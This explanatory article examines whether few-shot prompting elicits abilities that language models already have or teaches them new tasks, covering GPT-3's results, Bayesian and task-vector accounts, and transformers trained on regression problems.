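# In-context learning: an ability newly elicited or newly acquired?

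## What few-shot prompting is, and what "elicited" and "acquired" mean

In-context learning means that a language model does a task better because of text in its prompt, with no change to the model itself. The term spread with GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI presented in 2020. A user could type a few solved examples and an unsolved one, and GPT-3 would often solve the last one in the same way, whether the task was translation, trivia or three-digit arithmetic. Many people saw this as a new ability. Another interpretation is that the examples mostly show the model which familiar task the user wants, and that smaller, older models could already use them, but badly. The difference matters because, if examples bring out abilities that are already in place, an existing model may have others that nobody has found the prompt for, and a sudden rise in test scores may come from better prompting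 rather than a better model.

### Training, prompts and demonstrations

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. It takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In training, a program runs the function over an enormous body of text, checks at each point how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. A model with only this training is called a base model. To generate text with it, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again.

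Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, argued that a base model can learn tasks such as translation and question answering even though nothing in this procedure specifies them, because web pages contain many examples of people performing them in passing. Their training set, WebText, held slightly over eight million documents that Reddit users had linked to. In one document, a speaker uses a French phrase and the English follows in square brackets. A model that predicts the bracketed words well is, to that extent, translating. In their notation, a single-task system estimates $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$, whereas a general one has to estimate $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$, and the task can be given as text in the input. They trained four models on WebText, ranging from 117 million parameters to 1.5 billion for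 the largest, GPT-2.

GPT-3 is largely the same design on a bigger scale. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Strictly, only the largest is called GPT-3. The other seven let researchers compare models that differ in little except size, and much of the dispute depends on those comparisons.

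A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. One of the illustrations in the GPT-3 paper, minus one of its examples, runs:

```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
peppermint => menthe poivrée
cheese =>
```

If the model does the task correctly, it continues the prompt with *fromage*. The first line is an instruction, and the next two are demonstrations, or solved examples of the task. A prompt with no demonstrations is zero-shot, a prompt with one is one-shot, and a prompt with several is few-shot. GPT-3's few-shot tests typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, limited by the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once. An instruction need not be a sentence. Radford and colleagues got GPT-2 to summarize an article by putting "TL;DR:" after it.

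Fine-tuning resumes training on labelled examples of a particular task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. This changes the weights and produces a new model that does the task without examples in the prompt. Few-shot prompting does not change the weights, so the demonstrations have no effect once they are removed from the prompt.

The vocabulary has changed, which can mislead readers of the older papers. Radford and colleagues described their GPT-2 results as zero-shot, although their prompts for translation and factual questions included example pairs, which later usage would call few-shot. Brown and colleagues redefined the terms to remove this confusion, but kept the word "learning". In *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting methods, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) call that word misleading because the skill may already have been in the training data.

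### When does a model have an ability?

GPT-2's results on the LAMBADA test are an early example of why it is hard to say what a model can do. In the test, a model has to supply the missing last word of a passage. GPT-2 got 52.66% right. Most of its errors were words that could sensibly continue the passage but not end it, so Radford and colleagues added a filter that banned very common words, and accuracy rose to 63.24%. The filter did not change the model's weights, so it is unclear which figure measures GPT-2's ability.

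Cognitive scientists would use the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to base models. A base model may be unable to answer a false-belief test (which tests whether the subject can track another person's mistaken belief) in the format the testers require, but still show the competence in the probabilities it gives to possible completions.

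If failure doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, we still need a standard for when success shows that it has one. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) take up this problem in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They suggest that people who build and test models use a simple rule: a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some prompt and some setting of the other conditions. But a model given the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" can produce the correct answer just by following the instruction, which no one would call addition.

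They fix this by adding a condition. A model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions (the prompt, the method of picking tokens and so on), its output reliably succeeds across the range of test questions when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. As shorthand, they say that the model succeeds when it "tries", which does not imply that it has wishes or intentions. They also offer a behavioural test for trying. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters for the task, and otherwise stay the same. If 24 replaces 23, an adding model should answer 58. If the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34", it should still answer 57. A model given the output-57 prompt fails the first of these checks. Some people who design tests have adopted the idea of reliable success when the system tries, and *A Conceptual Framework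 for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) starts from it.

On this account, demonstrations work at least in part by getting the model to try the intended task rather than another. Fine-tuning is trickier because, strictly speaking, it produces a second model with its own abilities. But Harding and Sharadin accept that if fine-tuning takes very little compute compared with the original training, its success is indirect evidence that the first model already had the ability.

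Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, and acquisition means the model gaining one it lacked. The test above doesn't distinguish them. Suppose a prompt sets out an invented code in ten demonstrations, and the model then encodes new words correctly. Its outputs change with the words and stay correct when the layout changes, so it passes the test and counts as able to use the code. Here the code came from the prompt, but a model that knew the code from its training data would pass in the same way. To tell the two cases apart, one must also ask whether the prompt supplied the rule from input to output or only pointed to one the model already knew.

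Definitions differ on how reliably a model must succeed before it counts as having an ability. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that a language model gives nonzero probability to a great many strings of tokens, so a merely possible right answer is too weak a standard. They count only what a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and optimisation. Some of these behaviours turn up in ordinary use, while others sit in what they call the tail, rare in a single attempt but findable in many. Training that makes a tail behaviour common counts as elicitation, even when the gain on a benchmark is large. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a stricter bar, under which a model has a stable capability only if its chance of success clears a fixed threshold, which excludes lucky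 guesses. A problem that a model solves once in 200 attempts can therefore be within reach under the first definition but not a capability under the second. Either definition may suit a given purpose, but the claim that a model "already had" an ability means little without the number of attempts.

Light fine-tuning calls for a number too, and Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose one. They start from the observation that a hidden ability and an absent one can look identical zero-shot. What differs is how much information the training has to put in. Their measure, excess description length or EDL, adds up over the training examples how much worse the model predicts each answer on first meeting it than the finished model predicts answers it has never seen:

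$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right]$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss on new examples. If both are in bits, so is the total. In an invented case with yes-or-no answers, two models start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and both end at 0.1 bits. One reaches 0.1 bits after three examples, for a total of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 bits. The other improves evenly over a thousand examples, and its total is about 450 bits. The first looks like elicitation and the second like teaching. A small total doesn't prove elicitation, though, because a rule can be new to the model and still simple enough to fit into a few bits.

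If a model fails by default but succeeds reliably when the prompt is reworded, or when it sees demonstrations that point to the task without supplying its rule, it already had the ability. If it succeeds after a little tuning, it probably already had the ability, and that inference is safer the less information the tuning carried. Success after tuning on a hundred thousand labelled examples is hardly evidence about whether the model had the ability before.

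### Two questions that come apart

The argument over GPT-3 tends to conflate two questions. The first is whether the demonstrations in a prompt help the model locate a task it already knows, which is called task recognition, or teach it an unfamiliar rule through the input-output pairs, which is called task learning. The second is whether the ability to benefit from demonstrations was new in GPT-3 or weaker models had it too.

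It is tempting to slide from "the demonstrations only locate a task" to "so GPT-3 could do nothing new". That does not follow, because making use of demonstrations is itself an ability, and a model may have it or lack it. Every combination of answers is possible:

| Case | Within the prompt | Across generations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 translates after seeing English–French pairs | Locates: the translation skill comes from the training text | Already present in 2019, weakly |
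| GPT-3 fills in the last word of a LAMBADA passage | Locates: the demonstrations show that one closing word is enough | New with size: the smallest model does worse with them |
| GPT-3 strips stray symbols out of words | Perhaps teaches | Largely new with size: larger models gain much more from each demonstration |
| A small, old model picks up an invented code (hypothetical) | Teaches | Already present |

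On LAMBADA, demonstrations that end in a blank give a model much the same information as the word filter used with GPT-2, namely that the passage stops after the next word. Brown and colleagues found that this format improved GPT-3's accuracy by 10% and lowered the smallest model's by almost 20%. GPT-3 could hardly have learned much about English from a few dozen filled blanks, so the demonstrations were locating a task it could already do. The smallest model could not use the same hint, so showing that demonstrations elicit a skill in GPT-3 does not settle whether the ability to use them was newly acquired. The zero-shot runs also used a different layout, so the comparison mixes the effects of the demonstrations and the format.

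### The spectrum in the GPT-3 paper

Brown and colleagues explain in a footnote that they intend their terms to "remain agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks from the prompt or recognises patterns from training. In their section on limitations, they call this an uncertainty about their own results and describe a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the training data contains demonstrations of the same kind as those in the test. Further along, the model recognises the same task in a different format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a skill "de novo", with no pattern from training to recognise.

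"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" suggests that where GPT-3 falls between learning a task from the prompt and recognizing one from training may vary by task. The paper says translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining", which seems right, because a 2,048-token prompt has no room for the vocabulary of French. It lists unscrambling words and defining nonsense words as the tasks most likely to be learned from the prompt.

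Their search for leaked test questions gives that last judgement some support. When they looked in the training data for the reversed-word and anagram tasks, the matches were typically palindromes and trivial cases such as "kayak = kayak", not real unscramblings, so the model was probably not copying answers. But it may not have learned the skill from nothing, since its training data may well have included parts of the task, such as spelling a word out letter by letter, in other settings. Brown and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty, remarking that it is not clear what humans learn from scratch either.

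Brown and colleagues were more definite about the history. They credited Radford and colleagues with the earlier attempt at in-context learning, judged its results far worse than those of fine-tuning, and built GPT-3 to test whether the ability would grow with scale.

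## The view that demonstrations locate a task the model already knows

Ten solved sentences contain too little French vocabulary to teach the language, so a model that translates well after seeing them must already know it. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) used this observation in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* to argue that GPT-3 often does not learn a task from the demonstrations in its prompt. They think the demonstrations mainly help the model recognize a task it already knows, which they call "task location". If so, any other prompt that identifies the task equally well should work about as well as demonstrations.

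The argument for this view starts from the fact that a base model continues text in any way a writer might have. If a prompt has the line "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence, the most common failure is a second French sentence, because French sentences are often followed by more French. A line break after the sentence makes English more likely, and quotation marks around it help further, but neither rules out more French. Adding ten French sentences with their English translations nearly does, because text that has repeated a pattern ten times will probably repeat it again.

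Brown and colleagues had already published results that fit this view well. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences in a machine's translation also occur in a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. From Romanian into English, the full-size GPT-3 scored 19.9 with no demonstration, 38.6 with one and 39.5 with 64. One sentence pair can't teach a model much Romanian, yet it produced nearly all of the gain. Part of the jump may be due to a change in the prompt's layout, which wouldn't teach the model any Romanian either. The prompt with no demonstration was a question, while the others put an equals sign after the sentence.

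### The French-to-English test

Reynolds and McDonell tested whether a better layout could replace the demonstrations altogether. They used a standard set of French sentences from a 2014 translation workshop and two models, Babbage and Curie, that OpenAI offered through its paid online service. OpenAI had not published the models' sizes, and Reynolds and McDonell took them to be the GPT-3 models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They ran OpenAI's original prompts and two of their own. The "simple colon" prompt is just "French:" with the sentence after it and "English:" on the next line. The "master translator" prompt introduces a masterful translator who is about to render the phrase flawlessly. The BLEU scores were:

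| Prompt | Demonstrations | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original style | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's original style | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's original style | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt with no demonstrations beat OpenAI's style with ten, by 33.3 to 27.9. Adding ten demonstrations to the colon prompt raised its score by 0.1 points, which is the cleanest comparison in the table because only the demonstrations change. On Babbage, the colon prompt with no demonstrations scored slightly below OpenAI's style with ten, and the master translator prompt beat both. Adding a single demonstration made the colon prompt worse on both models. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that the model was treating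 the example's content as relevant, as if the next sentence continued the same story.

This is weak support for a general claim. They tested one task, translation, in one direction, for lack of money and time, and gave no margins of error. They add that small format changes improved many of GPT-3's other weak zero-shot results, especially in question answering, but they don't give the numbers. Translation is also the most favorable case for their view, and a result on French cannot show that demonstrations merely locate a task like unscrambling words.

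The baseline was also weak. With one demonstration, Curie scored 24.1 in Reynolds and McDonell's rerun, while OpenAI had reported 31.4 for the 13-billion-parameter model. They suggest that OpenAI had changed the models since, or that some unknown setting differed. OpenAI's score with 64 demonstrations was 38.3, five points above the colon prompt's score, but Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun that test because of limits on the online service.

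The models were probably smaller than Reynolds and McDonell assumed. In May 2021 EleutherAI, a grassroots research collective, ran OpenAI's online models on several standard tests and compared the scores with those in the GPT-3 paper. On HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest ending to a short scene, Babbage got 54.5% and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model 54.7%. Curie got 68.5%, close to the 67.4% of the 6.7-billion-parameter model. EleutherAI called the match suggestive but not ironclad. If Curie is the 6.7-billion-parameter model, its results should be compared with OpenAI's scores for that size, which were 15.5 with no demonstration, 31.6 with one and 36.4 with 64. The colon prompt then beats one demonstration as OpenAI ran it and falls about three points short of 64 demonstrations, which is a better result for Reynolds and McDonell than the comparison they made.

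A near-repetition of Reynolds and McDonell's test gives their result less support. In *Cedille*, a paper about a French language model, Müller and Laurent (2022) tried the labels "French phrase:" and "English phrase:" with no demonstrations. Babbage scored 24.56, about what Reynolds and McDonell had found, but Curie scored only 27.15 and Davinci, the largest model, 27.70. Müller and Laurent cut each output to one sentence, and they warn that scores of this kind depend heavily on such settings. So the finding that a bare prompt beats ten demonstrations may not hold up. Both tests do support the weaker claim that OpenAI's zero-shot wording understated what these models could do, since changing the labels raised Curie's score by at least eight points.

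A low average translation score can reflect bad translations or missing ones. Reynolds and McDonell noticed that when OpenAI's zero-shot prompt failed, the model often did not translate at all. Instead, it wrote another French sentence or a row of underscores, as if for a student to fill in. They predicted that excluding such cases would bring the scores with 0 and 64 demonstrations much closer together, but did not test this. They urged benchmark makers to report results both with and without these cases. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that its open model with 176 billion parameters had similar problems in zero-shot translation, running on too long or writing in the wrong language. More demonstrations greatly reduced both problems.

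If demonstrations mainly fix misunderstandings of this sort, they should help less when a model rarely makes them. *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (2023) reports that demonstrations brought no significant improvement over zero-shot prompts for *text-davinci-003*, a later OpenAI model with instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions).

Reynolds and McDonell thought GPT-3 was much better than earlier models at following abstract descriptions of tasks. They also said GPT-3 had opened up the possibility of specifying a task by demonstration, although GPT-2's developers had already used example pairs to make GPT-2 translate. Their claim that demonstrations locate a task the model already knows applied only to some tasks.

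### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put the idea of location into mathematics. To predict the next word of a document well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is. In a short biography, for instance, a name tends to lead to a nationality and then to an occupation. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property of a document its concept. A prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" is evidence for the biography concept, so the model continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In symbols:

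$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The right-hand side is an average over all possible concepts. Each concept contributes the prediction that would be right if that concept were certain, weighted by the concept's probability given the prompt. Demonstrations affect the average by changing these probabilities.

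Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a 2% probability that the user wants a translation, and that each demonstration is ten times as likely to appear in a list of translations as in other text. By Bayes' rule, each demonstration multiplies the odds by ten, taking them from 2 to 98 to 20 to 98, then 200 to 98, then 2,000 to 98. The probability is therefore about 17% after one demonstration, 67% after two and 95% after three. If the model gets 80% of sentences right when it translates and none when it does something else, its accuracy rises from 1.6% with no demonstrations to 14%, 54% and 76%. This looks like rapid learning, even though the model's skill at translation stays at 80% throughout.

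A clearer zero-shot prompt raises the starting probability. If the labels "French:" and "English:" raise it to 90%, accuracy is already 72%, and demonstrations can add at most eight points. Curie's scores with the colon prompt, 33.3 with no demonstrations and 33.4 with ten, are consistent with this.

Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the weight ends up on the right concept. Call the right concept $\theta^*$ and a rival $\theta$. After $n$ demonstrations, the prompt has changed the rival's weight, relative to that of $\theta^*$, by a factor of $\exp(n \cdot r_n(\theta))$, where

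$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

If $r_n$ settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. In the invented example, $r_n$ is $-\ln 10$, or about $-2.3$. The proof is hard because prompts are strange text. Real biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such joins make the evidence less clear. The proof therefore requires each demonstration to give more information about the concept than is lost at the joins, which is easier when demonstrations are longer. The inputs alone give some of this information, which fits with experiments where random labels in the demonstrations did little harm.

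The conditions are strong. The model has to match the statistics of its training text exactly. That text has to come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which produce tokens while moving at random among hidden states. The concept sets the probability of each move. Each demonstration has to end with a separator, such as a line break, that is not much more likely under one concept than another. The concept that generates the prompt has to be one of those that generated the training text.

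None of these conditions holds exactly for real models and web pages. The last one matters most because it ensures that the model never meets a new task, which assumes the location view's conclusion. With a real training set, it is hard even to check whether a given task appears in it.

Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset called GINC, with 1,000 training documents generated from five concepts. Small networks trained on it learned in context, and did better with more demonstrations and with longer ones. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts outside the training mixture, which suggests that these networks could locate a task they already knew but could not learn a new one from the prompt.

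On the version of GINC with a 50-token vocabulary, the best network was an LSTM, a design older than GPT-3's, which reached 95.8% accuracy with only 28 million parameters. Locating a task evidently doesn't require a large network if the training text is simple enough. Among networks of GPT-3's type, accuracy rose from 81.2% with 12 layers to 84.7% with 16, although both predicted ordinary text equally well. The theory does not explain that gain, but the margins of error overlap, so the gain may not be real. In some settings accuracy dropped with the first demonstrations and recovered with more, much as it did for the colon prompt. The order of four demonstrations could change accuracy by 10 to 40 points, and GPT-3 is similarly sensitive. Multiplying odds, as in the invented example above, gives the same result in any order, so it cannot fully explain these results.

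Later researchers relaxed the assumptions. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes an information-theoretic version in which the error is at most $\log(N)/\tau$, where $N$ is the number of components in the mixture and $\tau$ is the length of the context. Each time the number of components doubles, the context only has to grow by a fixed amount to keep the same bound.

This supports the Bayesian account but makes it harder to use as an argument for location, because the formula doesn't limit how many concepts there are. They could include every code that swaps the letters of the alphabet around, of which there are 26!, or about $4 \times 10^{26}$. A model that found the right one from a few demonstrations would have learned a code in the ordinary sense of the word, even though the mathematics would describe it as selecting a concept. The formula therefore covers both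 choosing from a short list of familiar tasks, which is location, and choosing from an enormous space of rules, almost none of which came up in training, which is hard to tell apart from learning.

### Task vectors

If demonstrations point the model to a task, something inside the model should indicate which task it is. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) looked for this in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers and hold a vector, or list of numbers, for every token after each layer. Hendel and colleagues gave models prompts like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and copied the vector at the last arrow from a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no demonstrations and replaced the arrow's vector at that layer with the copy. If the model now answers "Yellow", the copied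 vector must have carried the task. The first prompt ends with plum instead of corn to keep information about corn out of the vector.

The researchers tried this on 18 simple tasks with seven open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the vector, the models kept 80 to 90% of their few-shot accuracy, whereas with neither demonstrations nor the vector they reached only 10 to 20%. The vector could also override demonstrations. When the prompt demonstrated the past tense but the researchers inserted a vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For translation from French, the words closest to the vectors included "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt.

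Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens in a transformer. They shuffled the answers in the demonstrations so that the demonstrations no longer showed the task. Then, one head at a time, they replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and 448 heads, they summed the average outputs of the ten heads that raised it most and called the result a function vector.

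Adding the function vector to a prompt with no demonstrations raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters). These figures cover only questions the model could answer with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of the few-shot performance the vector restores. The vector also worked in ordinary prose. After the words 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of x 55% of the time with the antonym vector and 1.5% of the time without it.

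Todd and colleagues compare the vector to a reference to a function in a computer program, which triggers a procedure without containing it. Their evidence is that the vector stops working when they add it in the late layers, which suggests that the later layers have to carry out the task. One of their six tasks was to name a country's capital, and a sum of ten averages is unlikely to store the world's capitals, so the model presumably gets them from its weights. These results are about the closest anyone has come to observing task location.

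Researchers have connected such vectors to the Bayesian account in small transformers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes networks trained on artificial sequences, in which one layer builds a task vector and the next uses it to compute the probability of each training task. Swapping in the vector from a different sequence changed the network's predictions to fit that sequence's task. The evidence from large models is less clear. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) calls the Bayesian view the theoretical foundation for task vectors but notes that methods differ widely in where and how they extract them. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that injecting the vector into large models only partially recovers the effect of demonstrations.

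In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of which tasks have the worst shortfall. They conjecture that a task vector acts like a single demonstration that combines all those in the prompt. In the simplified transformers they analyse, one demonstration can only convey a rule $y = Wx$ in which the matrix $W$ has rank one, so it sends every input to a multiple of one fixed vector. Such a matrix cannot map $x$ to $y$ and also $y$ back to $x$ unless $y = x$ or $y = -x$.

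Dong and colleagues therefore predicted that task vectors would fail on two-way tasks, such as switching each letter to the opposite case. Llama-7B did this perfectly with ten demonstrations. With a task vector, it scored 91% for lower to upper case and 99% for the reverse, but only 55% when the prompts mixed the two, because it produced the right letter but got the case right only about half the time. The exceptions were copying (98%) and antonyms (73%), which they match to the two cases that the algebra allows. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if it comes close to few-shot accuracy and beats zero-shot. By that standard, Llama-7B forms no task vector for switching case, though it can do the task from demonstrations.

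Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, found a similar divide in newer models. They also tried storing more than one vector. At every attention head, the output $\mathbf{u}$ in the presence of demonstrations satisfies

$$\mathbf{u} = w\,\mathbf{u}' + \mathbf{b}$$

where $\mathbf{u}'$ is what the head would output if it ignored the demonstrations, $w$ is the share of its attention that stays on the rest of the text, and $\mathbf{b}$ is what it draws from the demonstrations. Xiong and colleagues averaged $w$ and $\mathbf{b}$ over a set of prompts, for all layers and positions, and applied them to new questions without demonstrations. They call this package a task operator. For the model Qwen3-8B, accuracy was:

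| Task | No demonstrations | Eight demonstrations | Task vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0% | 69% | 49% | 67% |
| Reversing a sequence | 0% | 67% | 9% | 60% |
| Removing duplicates | 0% | 77% | 9% | 66% |

A single vector recovers most of the gain on translation, where the skill is surely in the weights, but very little of it on reversing sequences or removing duplicates. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, Xiong and colleagues restricted the operator to the fixed wording around each question. Translation did not get worse, but reversing fell from 39% to 8%. Demonstrations of reversing may do more than identify a task, or the model may already be able to reverse a sequence but need steering at every step.

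Experiments of this kind can't distinguish between those explanations, because a vector that encodes a rule the model has just worked out would pass the same tests as a vector that points to one it already knew. Hendel and colleagues describe the part of the process that produces the vector as a "learning algorithm". Most of the tasks where vectors work well, such as capitals, plurals and translation, would have appeared many times in the model's training. The location view predicts success on these tasks, but that success is little evidence of how a model would handle a rule that its training text never contained.

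## The view that models learn new tasks from demonstrations

Brown and colleagues described GPT-3's training and use as meta-learning, or learning to learn, which has an outer loop and an inner loop. The outer loop is training, which slowly adjusts the weights over billions of tokens. In the inner loop, the trained model adapts to the task in each prompt it processes. They pointed out that a single sequence of training text sometimes repeats a small task, as a page of sums does. A model that gets better at the sums as the page goes on will predict the page more accurately, so training on such pages should favor models that can pick up a task from context.

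This picture fits both accounts of what demonstrations do. The outer loop might produce only a way of choosing among known tasks, or a general procedure for working out new rules from input-output pairs. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) notes that a model with such a procedure behaves from the outside like any standard learning algorithm, taking in a set of examples and returning predictions. The algorithm is odd in that it came from training and nobody wrote it.

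To show that a model has a procedure for learning new tasks from demonstrations, researchers need to know exactly which tasks it was trained on. They can't know this when the training data is web text, so the cleanest evidence comes from small transformers that were never trained on text.

### Transformers trained on regression problems

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer only on linear functions. A linear function multiplies each number in its input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With weights 2 and −1, the input (3, 1) gives 5. In the training data, each input had 20 numbers, and each prompt used 20 new random weights. The prompt listed inputs with their outputs, and the transformer had to predict each output from the pairs before it. The transformer had 9.5 million parameters, less than a tenth of the number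 in the smallest model in the GPT-3 paper.

They then tested the network on functions it had not seen. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the best possible method, finds the weights that fit the examples most closely and reaches zero error at 20 examples. The network did about as well as least squares at every prompt length they tried.

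Garg and colleagues found that the network did better than it could have by storing the functions from training and picking the closest one. It saw 32 million functions during training, and picking the best of these for each test prompt would have given an error of about 0.2. When they trained a network on only 10,000 functions, picking the best would have given an error of about 0.5, but the network's actual error was still close to that of the original.

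They had similar success with harder families of functions. A network trained on decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, learned unseen trees from 100 examples. The usual tree-fitting algorithms did much worse on the same problems.

### One step of learning without changing a weight

Learning normally means changing weights, so it is not obvious how a network with fixed weights could learn. To see one way it could, suppose the hidden rule is "multiply by 3" and the prompt has two demonstrations, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, followed by the query 4. The right answer is 12.

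An ordinary learner might start with a multiplier of $W = 0$ and improve it by gradient descent, the method that also trains language models. Each step changes the multiplier by

$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - W x_i)\,x_i$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With $\eta = 0.2$, the first step gives $W = 0.1 \times (3 \times 1 + 6 \times 2) = 1.5$, so the learner answers 1.5 × 4 = 6. A second step raises the answer to 9 and a third to 10.5.

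A transformer can reach the same 6 without storing a multiplier anywhere. Starting from $W = 0$, the answer after one step is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

The first demonstration contributes 0.1 × 3 × (1 × 4) = 1.2 and the second 0.1 × 6 × (2 × 4) = 4.8, for a total of 6. Each demonstration contributes its answer, scaled by the product of its input and the query. An attention head does nearly the same thing when it compares the current token with earlier ones and adds up information from them, weighted by how well they match.

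The next layer can take the second step if the first layer also subtracts the part of each demonstration's answer that it has already accounted for. That leaves 1.5 and 3 instead of 3 and 6. The second layer then adds 0.1 × (1.5 × 4 + 3 × 8) = 3, bringing the total to 9.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues introduced this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). To check whether training would produce it, they also trained a single attention layer on regression problems with ten-number inputs. After a correction for scale, its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand. When they gave it inputs larger than any in training, its predictions got worse to the same degree as those of real gradient descent. In this case, the outer loop sets the learning rate that the inner loop uses.

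Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched an improved version of it. But von Oswald and colleagues had simplified the attention layer by removing its softmax, the operation that makes the attention weights add up to one. The match was worse when they restored the softmax. They expected their account to explain only a limited part of what happens in large models.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) used the standard design to find which known algorithm a trained network most resembled. On inputs of eight numbers, a 16-layer network's predictions stayed very close to those of least squares. This held even with fewer than eight examples, when many rules fit the data equally well and least squares chooses the one with the smallest weights. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, a variant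 of least squares that pulls the weights toward zero. A one-layer network was closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close.

The researchers also trained a second, small network, called a probe, to read the least-squares weights from the first network's internal vectors. The probe did this well at around layer 12 and found an intermediate quantity in the calculation earlier, at around layer 7, which matches the order in which a person would compute them. Unlike a task vector in a language model, these weights can hardly represent a rule the network already knew, because the researchers drew the weights at random for each prompt.

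### How many tasks it takes

Garg's original network was trained on a new function in every prompt, whereas a language model is trained on a limited set of tasks, many of them over and over. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) imitated the language model's situation by training a transformer only on linear functions from a fixed list, then varied the length of the list.

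They compared the network with two ideal methods. The first averages the predictions of every function on the list, giving more weight to those that fit the demonstrations better. This is exactly what the Bayesian account of task location describes, and no method does better on the training data. The second is ridge regression, which fits a function directly to the demonstrations without using the list. It is the best possible method on unseen functions.

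With a list of up to about 64 functions, the network behaved like the first method, doing very well on functions from the list and badly on new ones. As the list grew, the network behaved more like ridge regression, and with about 32,000 functions it solved new problems almost as well as ridge regression.

The effect of extra training on the network also depended on the length of the list. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, more practice on the same functions tied the network more closely to them, as one would expect. Above the threshold, more practice made the network better at functions that were not on the list, even though sticking to the list would have given a lower training error. Raventós and colleagues considered whether the network just had too blurry a memory of the list, and built a version of the first method with deliberate blur. The network still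 did better than this version on new functions.

The threshold also grew slowly. It roughly doubled each time the input length doubled, from 8 numbers to 16 to 32, while the space of possible functions grew exponentially. If something similar is true of language, a model could learn new tasks even if its training set covered only a small fraction of the possible ones. Raventós and colleagues raise this possibility but add that nobody knows how to count the tasks in a body of text. It is currently unknown which side of the threshold GPT-3 was on, or whether it had one.

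### What counts as a new task

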